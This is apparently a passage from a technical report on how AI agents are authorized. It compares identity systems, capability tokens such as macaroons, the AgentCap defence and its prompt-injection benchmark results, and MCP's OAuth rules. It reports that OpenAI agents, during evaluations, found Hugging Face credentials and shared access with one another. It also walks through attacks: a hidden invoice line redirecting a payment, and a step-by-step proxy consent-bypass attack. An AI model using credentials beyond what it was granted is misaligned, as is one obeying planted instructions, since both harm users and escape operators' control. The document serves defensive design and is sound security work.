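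The user's and the agent's rights are usually recorded, but the task's rights have to be worked out from a sentence in everyday language. If the model does this after reading an untrusted document, whoever wrote the document can influence the result. If the operator writes one fixed set of rights for every task, the set will probably be too broad. If the set is very narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

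The intersection test also checks each item separately. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. An employee might be entitled to look up any one colleague's travel bookings, but all the bookings together could reveal which company her employer plans to buy. An agent could gather them all in a minute, and each lookup would pass the test.

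Another weakness is that the rule limits only the credentials an agent is supposed to have, so it gives little protection if the agent can obtain someone else's. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

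### How an agent proves who it is

Delegation depends on knowing which agent is calling. Many agents still identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string that a service issues to a customer. The key shows only that the caller has a copy of it, and NIST says that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Workload identity replaces the key with evidence about the running program, or workload. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator registers a name for the assistant and the conditions a program must meet to use that name, such as running from a particular software package on a particular group of machines. When the assistant starts, a SPIRE helper on the same machine gets details about the process from the operating system and compares them with those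 conditions. If they match, the assistant receives a short-lived signed document containing its name, so it doesn't need a stored password to get started. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a newer effort to standardise how programs carry such identities across systems.

It is not obvious what an agent's identity should cover. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes tying identity to signatures of the agent's current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. These checks would reveal if someone had replaced the model, and would help with what John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its level of trust stays the same. However, an agent misled by prompt injection would still pass, because its code and model are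 unchanged. The OpenID Foundation adds that two agents with the same model but different instructions can behave very differently, and that current systems have no standard way to represent the difference.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential. The foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. Short lifetimes are also easy to undermine with refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker warns that an attacker who finds a refresh token next to a short-lived token can keep renewing access.

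An operator can also keep credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each request as it goes out. Thakker considers this the only way to keep the key out of the agent when a service accepts only fixed API keys. Most companies that sell access to language models accept only such keys, according to the foundation's March 2026 response. But if the proxy adds credentials to any request the agent makes, an attacker who controls the agent can use them without stealing them. Thakker would therefore give the proxy a list of permitted destinations and have it check each agent's identity.

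Even a short-lived bearer token is open to misuse until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key that stays with the agent:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it can share.
2. It signs its request for a token with the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
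3. For every later call, the agent signs a short proof containing the time, the address it is calling and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof is recent, that it is for this address, and that its signature matches the key named in the token.

A thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key needed to sign a new proof. The foundation therefore wants agents to keep their private keys in protected hardware where they can.

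DPoP does not help if attackers can make their own tokens. Someone with a stolen signing key could forge a token that names their own DPoP key, and every proof would then be valid. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors stole a company's signing key, forged tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. NIST (2026) cites this attack in its guidelines on protecting tokens, which it finalised on 15 September. The guidelines therefore cover how to store signing keys and limit their use, as well as how to check tokens.

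### Asking for one action instead of a scope

Even a well-protected token may permit too much, because a service defines its scopes in advance and cannot create one for every possible amount and recipient. The user then has to approve a whole category of payments to let the agent make one.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) extend OAuth with a structured description of what the client wants to do. Each service decides which fields the description needs. A request for one payment might contain:

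```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "amount": "480.00 USD",
  "payee_account": "(the supplier's account number)"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to the user and attach them to the token. The payments service then checks each call against them and refuses any that doesn't match. This lets the service enforce permissions specific to the task, but only if it supports RAR and has defined suitable fields.

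In the invoice example, the $5,000 limit allows the $4,800 payment whether the limit is set in a list, a role or any of the other rules. A token that permits only a $480 payment to the supplier's account would block it. However, the operator's software would have to request that token before the model reads the invoice, using Alice's own words and a trusted record of the supplier's account. If the model fills in the request after reading the invoice, the request may be for $4,800 to the other account, and Alice would have to notice this on the approval screen.

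The Biometric Update article on limited authority describes a similar design for Emily, an employee who wants to view a company dashboard. The system shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the permitted action, which is submitting one request for viewing access. The permission works once and expires if unused, and a different dashboard would need a new confirmation. The record would be worthless if the agent could press the approval button itself, so for riskier requests the article recommends requiring something the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security device.

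### NIST's case for existing standards

NIST, the US standards agency, wants to build agent security on the identity systems that organisations already have. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate this with OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards. The August post gives a more detailed argument, describing shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access as old problems that agents make worse, and today's standards as the foundation for future agent protocols.

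The argument is convincing for those particular problems. Companies share passwords with agents because it is quick, not because they lack a standard. A new protocol would not change that unless it were easier to use.

Most respondents also appear to agree with NIST. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the concept paper drew about 650 responses. According to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve or change radically, with more favouring evolution. He gave no figures. A call for comments on identity standards probably attracts many people who work on those standards, so the majority is weak evidence that evolution is the right approach.

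Readers who commented on the August post raised a different objection. In a response titled "Identity Is Not Authority", David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argues that a system that has identified an agent and granted it access must still establish that the agent has authority for a specific consequential act, and should not carry out the act if it can't. Another reader pointed out that an agent may change tools or pass work to another agent after receiving permission. It may then be impossible to tell whether the agent is still doing what the user authorized, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

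The objection is correct, although it comes from blog comments and some of the commenters sell products in this area. In the intersection rule, for example, two of the three sets come from identities, but the task's set has to come from somewhere else.

The August post recommends RAR and other ways to narrow permissions, so NIST is not claiming that identity is enough. In October the agency published ten principles for agent identity systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They also call for several controls together against the confused deputy problem, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

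The harder disagreement is about agents that work across organisations. A reader from the company Hushmesh argued that anyone who accepts an agent's identity also has to trust the operator's staff, servers and key management, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together. The reader wants a new foundation that would make the dependencies verifiable. Kantara reached a related conclusion about risk assessment. It had planned to extend its human identity framework to agents, but decided that agents needed a separate one because they can exist for seconds and anyone can copy them at scale.

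This criticism is strongest for external agents from untrusted sources, which NIST's concept paper left out of the project's first stage. NIST has since added consumer uses, and NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) The identity company SpruceID has asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with capability models, in which the credential carries the permission and the system doesn't look it up by the caller's name.

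## Permissions carried by capabilities

A capability is a reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The system checks only that the reference is genuine and covers the requested action, not who is asking. This is enough because a program cannot forge a capability and has to get it from a current holder.

The word "capability" has other meanings in AI research. It can mean anything a model can do, and CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses it for labels attached to data.

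### How a program gets a capability

Dennis and Van Horn, researchers at MIT, introduced the term "capability" in 1966 in a design for an operating system that many users could share. As *Early Capability Architectures* explains, each running program had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry identified one object, such as a section of memory or a directory, and specified what the program could do with it. The program referred to an object by the position of its entry in the list and could not use any object that had no entry there.

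A program could start another program with an empty capability list. The parent could copy capabilities to the child's list only from its own, optionally with fewer rights, and could remove them later. This was useful for testing new code, since a faulty procedure could damage only the objects on its own list.

Later designers extended the idea to the components inside a program. In their object-capability model, one object can affect another only by sending it a message through a reference. There are four ways to obtain a reference:

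- Initial conditions: some references exist when the system starts. Alice's assistant might begin with references to her mailbox and her payments account.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another gets the only reference to it. If the assistant creates a helper to read invoices, nothing else can contact the helper at first.
- Endowment: the creator can give the new object any references it has itself. The assistant could give the helper the mailbox and withhold the payments account.
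- Introduction: an object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The assistant could later put the helper in touch with a currency converter.

Knowing an object's name does not give an agent a reference to it. If the helper's model followed a hidden instruction in an invoice, the helper still could not pay anyone, because it would have no reference to the payments account. But it could report a false amount to the assistant, which does have that reference.

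### The compiler without its licence

Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records because a customer typed the name of a file that the compiler could write to and she could not. Hardy proposed replacing both the names and the licence with capabilities:

1. When Tymshare installs the compiler, it gives the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file and no general right to write in the directory.
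2. A customer who wants debugging output obtains a capability for a file, using her own rights. She can't obtain one for the billing file.
3. She starts the compiler and hands it that capability.
4. The compiler writes the statistics through the first capability and the debugging output through the second.

If the customer types "(SYSX)BILL", the compiler receives only a string, which it cannot use to open the file. Nobody has to maintain a list of sensitive names, so a new sensitive file is protected from the start.

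*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this protection to two properties. A program cannot designate a resource without also having authority over it, and it has no ambient authority, so each request has to specify which permission it uses. The second property is not enough by itself, because a compiler with several separate keys could still try each one until the billing file opened.

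Capabilities don't fix the compiler's own bugs. The compiler could still write debugging output through the wrong capability, but this would damage only the statistics file.

Most agent tools accept names, as the original compiler did. The `send_payment` tool takes an account number as text, so an invoice can supply one. A capability version would take a payee reference, which Alice's bank creates when she adds a supplier. The hidden line could contain any account number but not a payee reference for it. To pay the stranger, the assistant would first have to add a payee, and Alice could keep that right for herself.

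### Macaroons

An operating system can protect a C-list on its own machine, but a credential sent over the internet is ordinary data and needs cryptography to prevent forgery. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. The code can itself serve as the key for another HMAC.

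Suppose it is ten o'clock and Alice's payments server has a secret root key, K. The server chooses a random identifier for the token and computes the first signature. The software around the assistant's model then adds three restrictions:

```
sig0 = HMAC(K,    identifier)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "payee = supplier's account")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount <= 480 USD")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "time < 10:10")
```

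The finished token contains the identifier, the three restrictions in readable form, and sig3, but not K or the earlier signatures. When a payment request arrives, the server uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain, and compares the result with sig3. It then checks the request against every restriction. A payment of $480 to the supplier at 10:04 passes, while a payment of $4,800 to another account fails two of the three checks.

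A holder can add a restriction because sig3 serves as the key for the next HMAC. For example, it can compute HMAC(sig3, "amount <= 100 USD") and pass on the new token with that signature. Adding "amount <= 5000 USD" would not raise the limit, since all the restrictions have to hold and the $480 limit is still there.

To remove the time limit, the holder would need to recover sig2 by running HMAC backwards. If it just deletes the line and leaves sig3, the server's recomputed chain ends at sig2, which doesn't match sig3. Changing $480 to $4,800 also fails, because it changes every later signature.

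This arithmetic protects against whoever receives the narrowed token, but not against whoever narrowed it, since they already had the wider one. If the assistant's model can still access the unrestricted token, a hidden instruction can make it use that token instead. The software must therefore add the restrictions and remove the model's access to the original token before the model reads the invoice.

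The three restrictions also don't limit the number of payments. Ten payments of $480 within the ten minutes would total $4,800, though all of it would go to the supplier. To prevent this, the server has to remember which identifiers it has already accepted.

Macaroons can also require proof from a third party, such as confirmation from a separate approval service that Alice has agreed on her phone. Whoever adds this restriction chooses a new key and encrypts one copy for the approval service and another for the payments server. The approval service checks with Alice and uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which might expire after a minute. The assistant sends both macaroons with its request. The second is tied to the first, so a dishonest server that receives the pair cannot reuse Alice's approval elsewhere.

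Birgisson and colleagues claim no real advantage for macaroons over older systems based on public-key certificates, except efficiency and ease of adoption. A service also needs the root key to check a macaroon, so outsiders cannot verify one. Biscuit, a similar token, solves this with public-key signatures. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) still chose macaroons for their agent system because Biscuit's cryptography is slower and its tokens are larger.

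The practical obstacle to using macaroons may be more important. In a talk, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and says the library that most people treat as the standard is quirky and not widely liked. He also shows that macaroons can work with OAuth, where a caveat can shorten an access token's lifetime or reduce its scope.

### Three objections and the replies

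Capabilities are almost as old as access lists but much less common. Miller and colleagues blame this partly on three beliefs: that capabilities are equivalent to access lists, that they cannot stop authority from spreading, and that nobody can revoke them.

The equivalence argument treats an access control list as a column of the access matrix and a C-list as a row, so the two seem to contain the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how they change. An access control list has to name everyone who may use a resource, and somebody must keep those names up to date, so in practice systems give permissions to a few stable user accounts instead of to each running program. A capability system needs no such names, so a program can create a helper, give it one reference, and discard the helper a second later.

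This reply is convincing for systems in 2003, when its authors knew of no access-list system that treated each running process separately. Frameworks such as SPIFFE now give individual programs their own names automatically, which reduces this difference. The other difference remains, because a program named in an access list can still do whatever the list allows, regardless of who suggested the request.

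The second belief comes largely from a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, one program handles public data and another handles secrets. The secret program may read the public file but must not write to it, because that could leak a secret. In Boebert's attack, the public program stores its write capability in the public file. The secret program reads the file, gets the capability, and can then write to the file.

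The attack works only if a program can read and write capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability operating systems keep capabilities separate from data, and a machine that a University of Chicago group began building in 1967 had separate registers for each. With this separation, the system can let data pass between two programs while blocking capabilities. In the object-capability model, a program also needs a reference to another program to send it anything, so unconnected programs cannot share authority.

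That answer does not carry over well to AI agents. Miller and colleagues accept that the objection holds for capabilities that are just bit strings, and macaroons and signed web tokens are of this kind. An agent that can see its token and send email can email the token to someone else. The designer has to keep tokens away from the model, or tie each one to a particular agent so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

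Suppose Alice's host wants to give the assistant access to the payments account and be able to revoke it later. The host creates two objects, F and R, and gives the assistant a reference to F. F passes every message to R, which passes it to the account, so the assistant can use F as if it were the account. The host keeps control of R and can revoke access by making R stop forwarding messages.

To end the access, the host tells R to stop forwarding. The assistant still has its reference to F, but it no longer provides access. If the assistant had shared F with a helper, the helper loses access at the same moment. Redell described this method in 1974, and the KeyKOS operating system later used it. An agent's host could do the same with a proxy between the model and a tool server.

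The forwarder adds a step to every call, and someone has to set it up before handing over access. For tokens, a short lifetime is often simpler. A service can also keep a list of cancelled tokens, or require fresh proof with each request that the permission is still valid, but either method means maintaining or contacting a central record again.

In a 2015 mailing-list thread named after the paper, Gutmann objected to these replies, arguing that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. He suggested "Monorail Myths Demolished" as a comparison. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz quotes in the same thread, liked the paper but thought it cheated by extending the capability model to answer each complaint.

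Leichter's complaint is weak on revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary object and needs no change to the model. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the "proofs" against capabilities got revocation wrong because they considered only who has access to what. Gutmann has a better case. *Paradigm Regained* shows that capability systems can meet the objections and names systems that did, but most of them were research projects. The paper barely addresses whether ordinary programmers would use forwarders and separate references correctly.

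### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply capabilities to AI agents and test the result. Their software stands between an agent and its MCP servers. When the model proposes a tool call, it also has to declare an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`. A policy engine outside the model issues a token for the call only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
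2. The operator's catalogue includes the requested capability.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source and do not come only from untrusted text.
4. The policy permits this capability for the declared intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent has already obtained any capability that this one requires. In the sample banking policy, it must be able to check the balance before it can send money.
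7. The new capability would not form a forbidden combination with those the agent already has.

The token is signed and names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. In the banking policy, it lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. A separate gateway checks the signature, expiry time and number of calls remaining before forwarding anything to the tool server. It also rejects a token that the engine has revoked or that a different agent presents.

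An agent can pass some of its authority to a worker agent. The worker's token must have the same action and resource as the parent token. It cannot allow more calls or expire later, and it must allow at least one fewer handover to other agents. For example, a supervisor with three calls, 30 seconds and two handovers left could give a worker one call, ten seconds and one handover. The supervisor cannot narrow the resource, such as from all transfers to transfers under $500, although a macaroon would allow this.

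The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with every denied or abnormal call, so it falls to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second such call and goes into the sandbox after the third. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so by these figures a single denial would block payments until about 79 normal calls had restored the score. An attacker who cannot steal anything might still disable the agent by provoking denied or abnormal calls.

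Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks that put malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo supplied 949 attacked tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent supplied 1,054. They ran each task with and without AgentCap on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4's reasoning switched off.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
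|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either exploited gaps in the policy or were meant only to produce a misleading written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

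The fall in successful attacks is too large to be mostly chance, even though each figure comes from a single run. However, Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They fixed the policies before testing and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, but a real operator does not have a list of everything users will ask for. The results therefore probably overstate what a typical operator would get.

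Policies are easy to get wrong. A tool for analysing AgentCap policies found that nobody could ever use the `delete_customer` permission in a customer-service policy, because one rule required a capability that another rule excluded.

### The declared intent

Suresh and Gao point out that the model supplies the declared intent, so the declaration is not evidence of good behaviour. A model that has followed the hidden instruction in Alice's invoice can declare `pay_bill` as easily as one that hasn't. The declaration stops a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, but it can't reveal that the declared purpose was false from the start.

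Protecting Alice's payment therefore depends mostly on checking where the arguments came from. The sample banking policy protects only the recipient. It would reject the stranger's account, which appears only in the invoice, provided that the supplier's real account appears in a trusted source. If the hidden line had kept the supplier's account and changed only the amount, the same policy would allow the $4,800 payment. The operator would have to protect the amount as well, so that the policy accepted only Alice's $480.

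This also makes AgentCap less like Hardy's solution than its terminology suggests. Hardy's customer hands over a reference to the file, so naming the file and authorizing its use are the same act. In AgentCap, the model still names the recipient in text, and a policy engine then decides whether to issue a token. The token makes the decision hard to forge or reuse, but the quality of the decision depends on the policy. In one of Suresh and Gao's smaller tests, a system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its allowance ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls.

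### Who knows what the task needs

Advice on agents increasingly favours permissions limited to a single task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each capability specify the resource, the operation, limits on the arguments, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval it needs.

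Veski and colleagues note that a macaroon's design guarantees that its authority can only shrink, but does not determine how much authority a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" needs. Their system, CAPMAS, uses a small language model that compares the request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects the closest matches. This selection happens before any agent starts work, so a document the agents read later cannot expand it.

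In tests with up to 3,100 possible operations, CAPMAS selected exactly the right permissions for about 90% of requests, in less than 20 milliseconds. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had if they had received all of the user's permissions. This is impressive for a research system, but about one request in ten would still begin with the wrong permissions. The permissions are also fairly broad. Choosing "make payments" and leaving out "read payroll" is much easier than finding the right payee and amount.

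*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) presents an optimistic view of this problem. It argues that companies gave permissions to job roles because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. The paper also argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. This holds only if the agent can't find a credential elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found credentials elsewhere when they attacked Hugging Face.

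The optimism is reasonable for tasks such as paying an invoice, where Alice's request settles most of the details, but less so for a request like "find out why our costs rose", because nobody knows at the start which files the agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that an agent can discover new subgoals as it works, so the authority it needs may change. It also states that no known system lets the planning model consider how much extra authority each possible step would require.

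Surapani and colleagues suggest that a manipulated prompt could ask for broader permissions than the user intended. They recommend judging these systems by wrongly refused calls, the burden on users, delay and the quality of records, as well as by the attacks they stop. By that standard, the evidence for task-based permissions is still limited, because tests usually measure attacks and completed tasks but not how often real people have to step in.

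### What a hijacked agent can still do

A capability limits the damage a misled agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from being misled. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a program that issues and checks narrowed tokens, and acknowledges that an attacker with full control of an agent can use everything in the agent's current grant. With her plugin's usual permission, Alice could lose $5,000 to anyone. With the three-restriction macaroon, she could lose at most $480, and only to her own supplier, provided that the payments server accepts the token's identifier only once. Without that check, the agent could repeat the payment until the ten minutes ran out.

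Narrow capabilities can be dangerous in combination. If the assistant can read one confidential message and send one email, a hidden instruction can cause it to leak the message. AgentCap addresses this by forbidding certain combinations, but this also blocks legitimate tasks that need both capabilities, such as forwarding the message to Alice's lawyer.

*L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that hides each tool from the model unless the model has a capability token for it, so a prompt cannot cause the model to call a hidden tool. Hiding tools does not control the arguments passed to visible tools, so the runtime also checks each token's scope at the time of the call.

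### Costs and where each approach fits

Capabilities are faster, but not by enough to settle the choice. Veski and colleagues report that their agents could narrow a token 30 times faster than with OAuth Token Exchange, which contacts a central server each time, and that the delay from delegation fell by half. But language models usually take far longer to respond than either method takes to produce a token. The saving would mainly help a company that runs many agents at once and doesn't want them all waiting for the same server. CAPMAS still contacts its central server when a service checks a token.

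The larger drawbacks of capabilities are administrative. With an access list, Alice's bank can see in one place everyone who may use her account, and it can remove a name. With capabilities, it would have to track every token it issued and any narrower copies holders made. An identity system also fits the login software companies already have, whereas macaroons would require each tool developer to adopt an unfamiliar format.

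Identity is the better basis for decisions about lasting relationships, such as which employees may use an assistant and which assistants a bank will deal with. Capabilities suit short, well-defined actions, especially payments, deletions and jobs that an agent hands to a helper. Open-ended tasks fall between the two and are difficult to handle with either.

The approaches also overlap. CAPMAS starts with an ordinary login and never issues a permission that the user lacks. An OAuth token with Rich Authorization Requests can specify a $480 payment to one account, which makes it very close to a capability even though an identity system issued it. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He had a commercial reason to prefer systems built entirely on capabilities, because he worked for the company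 that sold one, KeyKOS.

His warning does apply if the payments server accepts Alice's macaroon but also still accepts the assistant's general token, with its $5,000 limit. The hidden line then only has to get the assistant to use the general token. The macaroon's restrictions also depend on the payments server to enforce them, and a server that doesn't check the amount will send $4,800 just as it would send $480.

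## What a tool server is trusted with when it is connected

A tool server is trusted with more than enforcing payment limits. Once connected, it can also access things that belong to the user, and its developer can add text to the model's context. MCP has rules for some of this and leaves the rest to host and server developers.

### What each side hands over

A local server usually has all the user's rights on her machine, so it can read her files and send them elsewhere before the model has called any tools. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can add a second command to the line in a settings file that starts the server, and that this command can upload the user's private keys. It requires a client that offers one-click setup to show the full command and wait for approval, but only recommends running the server in a sandbox with limited access to files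 and the network.

A remote server has no direct access to the machine. It receives the arguments of each call and usually a token, and it often holds other credentials for the services it connects to. During authorization, the client also fetches web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address inside the operator's network, such as the one where cloud machines collect their credentials, and the client's error messages may reveal what that address returned.

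Both kinds of server put their tool descriptions into the model's context. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that admitting a server therefore usually means admitting every tool it offers now or adds later. The certificate on an encrypted connection shows that the host has reached the address it asked for, but not whether a particular company should use that server, or for what kind of data.

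Permissions also add up across servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent can use the combined permissions of all its tools. Servers also tend to request more scopes as they gain features, and nobody removes the old scopes when a feature is dropped.

### The authorization flow

For remote servers, MCP's authorization rules determine which tokens a server should accept and what it may do with them. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, uses the example of an assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company file store it has never contacted. The file store is the OAuth resource server. The basic exchange is the one Alice's client goes through: a refused request, her approval in the browser, a code and then a token. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, it includes these safeguards:

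1. When the file store refuses the first request, it points to a document listing the authorization servers it trusts. The assistant chooses one and records its identifier, called the issuer.
2. The assistant generates a random secret and sends a hash of it with the authorization request. It also names the file store in a field called `resource`.
3. The authorization server returns the code, ideally with its issuer identifier, which the assistant compares with the one it recorded.
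4. When the assistant exchanges the code for a token, it sends the secret itself and names the file store again.
5. The file store must reject the token if it was issued for another service.

The secret in steps 2 and 4 is part of a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A thief who intercepts the code cannot exchange it without the secret.

The `resource` field prevents a dishonest file store from presenting the token it received to another server that trusts the same authorization server. The client must always send the field, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the field protects the token only if the authorization server supports it.

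The file store may need to call another company's service, such as a storage provider. It must not forward the assistant's token to that service. Instead, it acts as an OAuth client and gets a separate token for the storage provider. Forwarding the assistant's token, known as token passthrough, could make requests appear under the wrong identity in the provider's logs. It would also let someone with a stolen token use the file store as a relay.

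All of this is still optional, and the flow does not apply to local servers. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorization.

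In the cached cases, a server gets permission once, stores the result, and then carries out calls from anyone who can reach it. If a user has authorized such a server to use her social media account, a stranger's agent may be able to use the account too. The danger depends heavily on who can reach the server, so caching is less worrying when the server runs on a laptop and only one assistant can call it than when it is on the open internet. But some of the faults were clearly serious. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight that could let attackers run commands on the server.

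### The proxy-server attack

Some tool servers are proxies for another company's service. Suppose a proxy connects assistants to an online calendar. It uses one client ID with the calendar company for all its users, and it lets new assistants register automatically. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

1. The user connects her own assistant through the proxy and approves the access on the calendar company's website. The company stores a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the proxy's client ID.
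2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. She clicks the link, and her browser presents the cookie to the calendar company. The company recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen.
5. The company sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a calendar token. The proxy then creates its own code for the attacker's client.
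6. The proxy redirects her browser to the attacker's return address, with the proxy's code attached.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for an MCP token and can use her calendar through the proxy.

The proxy is a confused deputy because the user allowed it to access her calendar for her own assistant, and it used that permission for someone else's assistant.

| What the proxy must do | Effect on the attack |
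|---|---|
| Show its own consent page for each new client before contacting the calendar company | Blocks step 4, unless the user approves the unfamiliar client |
| Tie any remembered consent to one client | Prevents the proxy from treating her approval in step 1 as approval of the attacker's client |
| Store the random value that tracks the request (`state`) only after she approves | Prevents the attacker from skipping the proxy's consent page with a specially made link |
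| Accept only the exact return address that the client registered | Doesn't block step 6, because the attacker registered that address, but blocks a link that combines an honest client's ID with a different address |

PKCE doesn't help here because the attacker's own client started the request, so the attacker has the secret. The audience check doesn't help either, because the final token was issued for the proxy and the attacker uses it there. The defence therefore depends on the new consent page, which has to show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists bypassing this page as one of nine types of flaw in servers that use OAuth.

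### What the July 2026 revision changed

Tabata counts six refinements to authorization in the revision and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. The most important is probably the issuer check in step 3 of the file-store example, which protects against a "mix-up" attack. An assistant may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one can try to make the assistant send that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE cannot stop this because the assistant sends the attacker the secret along with the code.

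The new check has a gap because authorization servers are advised, but not required, to send the issuer identifier. Clients must compare the identifier if they receive one, but if an honest server neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later revision is expected to make sending it mandatory.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also clarifies that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them. A client must store them under that issuer's name and must not use them with any other authorization server. If a tool server switches to another authorization server, the client has to register again.

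The revision deprecates the automatic registration that the proxy attack relies on. Under the preferred method, a client's ID is a web address that leads to a description of the client, so the authorization server can look up a client it has never encountered without keeping a permanent record of it. An attacker can publish a description too, and as Dissanayaka explains, the method only postpones the decision about whether to trust the client until the time of the request.

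When a client runs on the user's own machine, the description doesn't prove which program is making the request. A malicious program can present a legitimate client's address and wait for the code on a local port. The user then sees the legitimate client's name on the approval screen. The proxy attack will also remain possible for some time, because automatic registration is still available for older systems and deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months.

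Another change removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier to send back. Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity, even though it resembles a capability. Servers are advised to tie each identifier to a user, so that a stranger who guesses the identifier for Alice's cart cannot open it.

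Under the guidance for long tasks, an assistant that needs a wider scope should request it together with the scopes it requested before. This keeps the assistant from losing permissions halfway through a task, but its access tends to grow as the task goes on.

### What MCP leaves to others

The authorization flow doesn't stop Alice's $4,800 payment. The issuer check passes, and the payments server can make the payment without forwarding her token.

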